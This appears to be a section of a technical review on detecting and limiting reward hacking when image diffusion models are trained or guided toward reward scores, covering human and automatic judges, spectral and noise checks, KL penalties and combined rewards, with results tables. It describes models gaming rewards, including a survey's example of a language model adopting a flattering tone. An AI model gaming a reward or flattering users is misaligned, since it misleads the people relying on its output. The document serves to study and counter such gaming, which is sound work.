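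One way to compare two methods is to match their guidance scores and then compare everything else. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains each model on the aesthetic score until it reaches about 6.0, compares the other metrics, and repeats the comparison at other reward levels. The paper's own method was largely stable below 7 but got slightly worse late in training, which a comparison at 6.0 alone would have missed. For guided samplers, the same check would mean adjusting each method's scale until the scores match. The scale-matched CFG comparison in *Guidance Matters* instead equalises guidance strength.

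### People and models as judges

A blind test should hide which method made each image, randomise the order and allow ties. It also helps to ask separate questions, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, did. They trained the image generator FLUX.1 to write requested words in its pictures. The reward was the accuracy with which an optical character recognition (OCR) program could read the words. They compared their method, GDRO, with an existing reinforcement learning method, Flow-GRPO, at two stages of training. Twenty-one people judged 20 groups of four images:

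| Model | OCR score | Best text accuracy | Best prompt match | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained models | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained models, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 had little to do with correct spelling. Flow-GRPO had made the words larger and straighter, which helped the OCR program but crowded out the rest of the picture. The program also gave only 0.50 to slanted words that people could read correctly. Each question received 420 votes, but these covered only 20 groups of images, so the percentages are less certain than the number of votes suggests.

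People can also notice problems that nobody thought to measure. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows a model that, late in training, added people the prompt had not mentioned and drifted toward an animated style. Molecules are hard to judge by eye, but plausibility tests such as PoseBusters can catch some of these problems.

Automatic judges are cheaper, but many miss obvious flaws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested them on 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, where one image had visible artefacts and the other had none. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the clean image got the higher score, with ties counted as half:

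| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 |

The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher more often than the clean one. UnifiedReward scored the clean image higher in 86 pairs, the flawed image higher in 24, and both equally in the other 92. ArtifactReward, the paper's own judge, uses a vision-language model to check whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers tuned the wording of its prompt on about 200 labelled images, which may give ArtifactReward an advantage on similar examples.

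### GDRO's corrected score

Wang and colleagues also tried to build a warning sign into the score itself. UnifiedReward rates an image's prompt match, coherence and style from 1 to 5. If r is the original reward and û the average of the three ratings, then

corrected score = r(û − 3) + 0.2

The 0.2 only makes the curves easier to plot. As Flow-GRPO's OCR score rose from 0.871 to 0.954, û fell from 3.40 to 3.29 and the corrected score fell from 0.548 to 0.481. The formula therefore showed a decline that the reward did not, and human judgements confirm it.

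The corrected score did not show how early the decline began. The untrained model has a corrected score of 0.449, the lowest of the four, because it often misspells the words. Yet people chose its images for quality nearly twice as often as the earlier Flow-GRPO model's, and four times as often as the later one's. A user who stopped training at the peak of the corrected score would already have lost image quality.

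The result also depends heavily on subtracting 3 from û, which Wang and colleagues chose because û usually lies between 3 and 4. Multiplying r by û alone would give 2.96 for the earlier Flow-GRPO model and 3.14 for the later one, so the more heavily gamed model would score higher.

The prompt-match rating is also misleading on GenEval, whose prompts list objects but barely describe the scene. A flat drawing of the right objects matches these prompts well, so the rating rose during training as the pictures lost detail. Wang and colleagues therefore left it out for GenEval. Flow-GRPO's corrected score then fell from 0.476 to 0.464 late in training, whereas with the rating included it would have risen from 0.507 to 0.509. Someone still has to look at the images for each new task to find which ratings are misleading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UnifiedReward tracks only the trend of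 reward hacking, not its exact degree.

### Distance from the base model and variety

CMMD, the distance between image sets used in *MIRA*, compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. Let k(x, y) be a similarity that is 1 when two images have the same CLIP features and approaches 0 as the features move apart. For guided images x and base-model images y, the distance is

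E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where x′ and y′ are other images from the same sets. Two sets from the base model should also go through the calculation, to show how large the distance can be by chance. In the experiments of *MIRA*, CMMD separated heavily optimised images from lightly changed ones.

However, a large CMMD distance does not prove gaming, because even exact sampling from the tilted distribution moves away from the base model. Gaming can also produce a small distance if it affects few images. If a fraction p of the guided images are gamed and the rest are ordinary, the distance is p² times that of a fully gamed set, so flat blue rectangles in 10% of the images would produce 1% of the full distance. Inspecting the individual images farthest from all the base model's samples can help reveal such cases. CMMD also uses CLIP features, as many guidance scores do, so both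 may miss a change that CLIP cannot detect.

Variety should be measured separately for each prompt, because images from many different prompts look varied as a set even if each prompt always gives the same picture. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates several images per prompt and averages the dissimilarity between their features in DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. In its experiments, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval without any penalty raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but reduced variety from 21.8 to 15.9. A fall in variety can indicate gaming but doesn't prove it, because a correct tilt toward a narrow preference also reduces variety.

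### Altered copies and fine detail

If a guidance score depends on an exact pattern of pixels, small changes to the image should lower it sharply. The augmentation check shifts, resizes or lightly compresses the finished image and computes the score again. Suppose a guided image's score falls from 0.86 to 0.70, while base-model images typically lose 0.02. That difference would make the guided image's score suspect. The base-model comparison is needed because some changes should affect the score, such as a crop that cuts off a letter.

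The evidence for this check is indirect. Averaging gradients over altered copies helped Shen and colleagues, and Kim and Sim linked sharper rewards to lower held-out scores, but neither result shows how well the check separates gamed images from good ones. The check cannot detect the error in the black duck that turned white, because the duck stays white after a small shift. It is also much less useful if the sampler used the same augmentations during guidance.

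Frequency analysis splits an image into patterns from coarse to fine and measures the power in each. *Spectral Evolution Search* notes that the power in natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Extra power in the finest patterns can reveal unnatural texture. The images should be compared with base-model images for the same prompts, since fur and leaves contain more fine detail than a clear sky. The check does not record where the detail is, so it would miss a face with its eyes in the wrong place.

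### Noise levels along the path

The same analysis works on an intermediate state. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) gives its expected power at frequency f:

P_t(f) = a_t² P_1(f) + s_t²

Here P_1 is the power of the finished image, and the noise adds the same power at every frequency. Suppose P_1 is 0.04 at some fine level of detail. On the straight-line path at t = 0.5, the expected power is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.26. A measured value of 0.31 would be 19% too high and may mean that guidance added a pattern, because an average over 10,000 frequencies would typically vary by only about 1.4%.

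Checking the noise's spectrum can catch patterns that a test of its length would miss, such as the gradient component of 49 in the earlier example of a 256 × 256 colour image. That component accounts for only 1.2% of the total power, but if it falls within 1% of the frequencies, it roughly doubles the power there. The spectrum check also fails if the component is spread evenly over all frequencies, because the spectrum then looks normal.

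A trained network can also estimate how noisy a state is. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Noise Shift for Denoising Generative Models via Noise Awareness Guidance*, trained such an estimator on ImageNet and applied it to an ordinary flow model. At t = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the states the flow model generated looked noisier than they should have. Small errors can have this effect because they act like extra noise. At t = 0.5, for example, random errors of size 0.1 raise the noise from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51, the level expected at t = 0.49.

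Unguided sampling also drifts, so guided runs should be compared with the base model's unguided runs, not with the nominal noise schedule. The estimator should also detect a sampler that removes too much noise, as early projection can, but Zhong and colleagues did not test projection or reward guidance. They warn that a correct noise level does not guarantee a good image. CFG can reduce the drift, so strong CFG might do well on this check while oversaturating the images.

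Another path check measures how probable the states are under the base model. A flow model can in principle calculate the density of a sample by tracking how its velocity field stretches and compresses space, but this requires many extra network evaluations. The length of the score function at each step is a sign that takes less computation. The penalty in *MIRA* uses this length, and the measured drift grew as direct noise optimisation took more steps. Unusually high density is also suspicious, as the earlier example of all-zero noise shows.

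### Plausible answers to ambiguous measurements

In an inverse problem, a small residual means that a sample fits the measurement, but many wrong images may fit equally well. In phase retrieval, for example, the measurement records the strength of each frequency in an image but not its position. A face turned upside down or with inverted colours gives the same measurement as the original, so all three images have the same residual.

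Kocabas, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best-of-k*, use the base model to choose between such solutions. They add noise to a candidate x, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from x:

prior consistency = −average of |x − D(x + σε)|²

where D is the model's prediction of the clean image. The average covers several noise sizes σ. Values closer to zero mean a more consistent image.

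This measure can favour images that are too simple. Suppose each number in the data is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and σ = 1. The best prediction is then half the noisy value. An ordinary sample has an average squared error of 0.5 per number, while a sample of all zeros has an error of only 0.25, even though real data would never look like that. A consistency far above the usual range is therefore as suspicious as one far below it.

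Kocabas and colleagues added the check to DAPS, an existing sampler that alternates between removing noise, fitting the measurement and adding noise back. Their version runs four candidates together and replaces the less consistent ones. They classified the results by comparing them with the true images:

| Images and method | Faithful | Upside down or colours inverted | Failed | No faithful image among four |
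|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, DAPS | 79.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Faces, with the check | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| ImageNet, DAPS | 38.5% | 42.0% | 19.5% | 25% |
| ImageNet, with the check | 45.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 15% |

The check helped much more with faces, which are nearly always upright, than with the varied photographs in ImageNet, where the share of failed images rose. The new sampler also estimates the spread of possible images differently, so the check may not account for the whole improvement.

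The last column shows why best-of-k results can mislead. Many papers report whichever of k runs came closest to the true image, but a user does not have the true image to compare against. A single DAPS run on a face produces an unfaithful image 20.5% of the time, but only 4% of sets of four runs contain no faithful image. On ImageNet, the figures are 61.5% and 25%. Reporting the best of four hides most of the failures. Averaging over all runs avoids this, as does choosing an image by a rule that does not use the true image.

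Failures are also correlated across repeated runs on the same image. If each run had the same independent chance of failure, four runs would all fail only 0.2% of the time on faces and 14% on ImageNet. The actual rates are higher because some images are harder than others, so rerunning the sampler does not reliably fix a failure.

### KL penalties

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL distance from the base model. The same penalty defines the tilted distribution. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that it mainly slows gaming. Models trained with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but showed similar gaming once they reached a similar reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* likewise reports that KL constraints, together with other limits on training, delay reward hacking.

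One reason is that some forms of gaming need little KL distance from the base model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model that adopts a flattering tone. For images, suppose a misleading feature appears in 1% of the base model's samples. Making it appear in every sample, with no other change, gives a KL distance of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, about the same as best-of-200 sampling.

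The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better when it targets suspicious samples. They look for images that rank high on the training reward but low on two other scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For instance, an image might beat 95% of its batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the other scores. The disagreement is then 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Their method penalises only the roughly 10% of samples with the largest disagreement and regularly updates the reference model. After 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, they measured:

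| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every sample | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on suspicious samples | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |

Penalizing every sample seems to prevent gaming, but the model trained that way also reached a much lower GenEval score. It may simply have been at an earlier stage, which would be consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding. The targeted penalty did better than no penalty at nearly the same GenEval score, so it did more than slow training. HPSv3 still fell below the untrained model's value, so the targeted penalty did not eliminate gaming.

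### Combining several rewards

Combining rewards should make gaming harder if their flaws differ, but it helps less when they share an error. In the earlier model of two metrics with a shared error, selecting images 3 points above average on one metric raises true quality by 1 point. Selecting images 3 points above average on the mean of both metrics raises it by 1.2. Averaging an unlimited number of such metrics would remove their separate errors, but the gain would still be only 1.5 because the shared error would remain.

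Liang and colleagues found that a model trained only on GenEval produced the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward made the scenes richer. With enough training, shortcuts could still dominate, so they recommend stopping early.

Some of this benefit may come from weaker optimisation. All models in the benchmark trained for 300 iterations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a GenEval score of 0.64 when trained on GenEval alone, but only 0.50 when trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. A fairer test would stop training the single-reward model when it reaches 0.50, then compare its images with those from the multi-reward model.

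Combining rewards does little to fix a flaw that none of them measures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, with four different rewards: a preference score, an object detector, a prompt-matching model, and the preference score and detector combined. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

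Adding a reward that targets this flaw worked better. For the smaller Janus-Pro, GPT-4o rated realism at 0.45 after training on the preference score alone, 0.48 with the object detector added, and 0.58 with ArtifactReward added as well. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.60 to 0.52, perhaps because the colours became less vivid.

### When a check becomes a target

Once ArtifactReward is part of the training objective, a high ArtifactReward no longer shows that the images are free of artefacts, because the model may have learned to raise the score without removing them. The improvement in GPT-4o's ratings is therefore better evidence. The same problem affects the variety measured in *GARDO*. The full method rewards images for being far apart in DINOv3's features, and its variety score, 25.0 compared with 21.8 for the untrained model, is measured in those same features. Measuring variety with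 a different image network would be a more independent check.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that using a check to decide when to stop also puts optimization pressure on it. That pressure is much weaker than when a sampler follows the check's gradient. Choosing one of four guidance strengths gives a flawed judge only four chances to be wrong, while 50 gradient steps can steer the sample toward outputs it misjudges. It makes sense to use the low-compute checks while tuning a sampler and to keep one judge and one set of prompts for the final test. If that test leads to another change in the sampler, the next test needs new prompts, and preferably a new judge.
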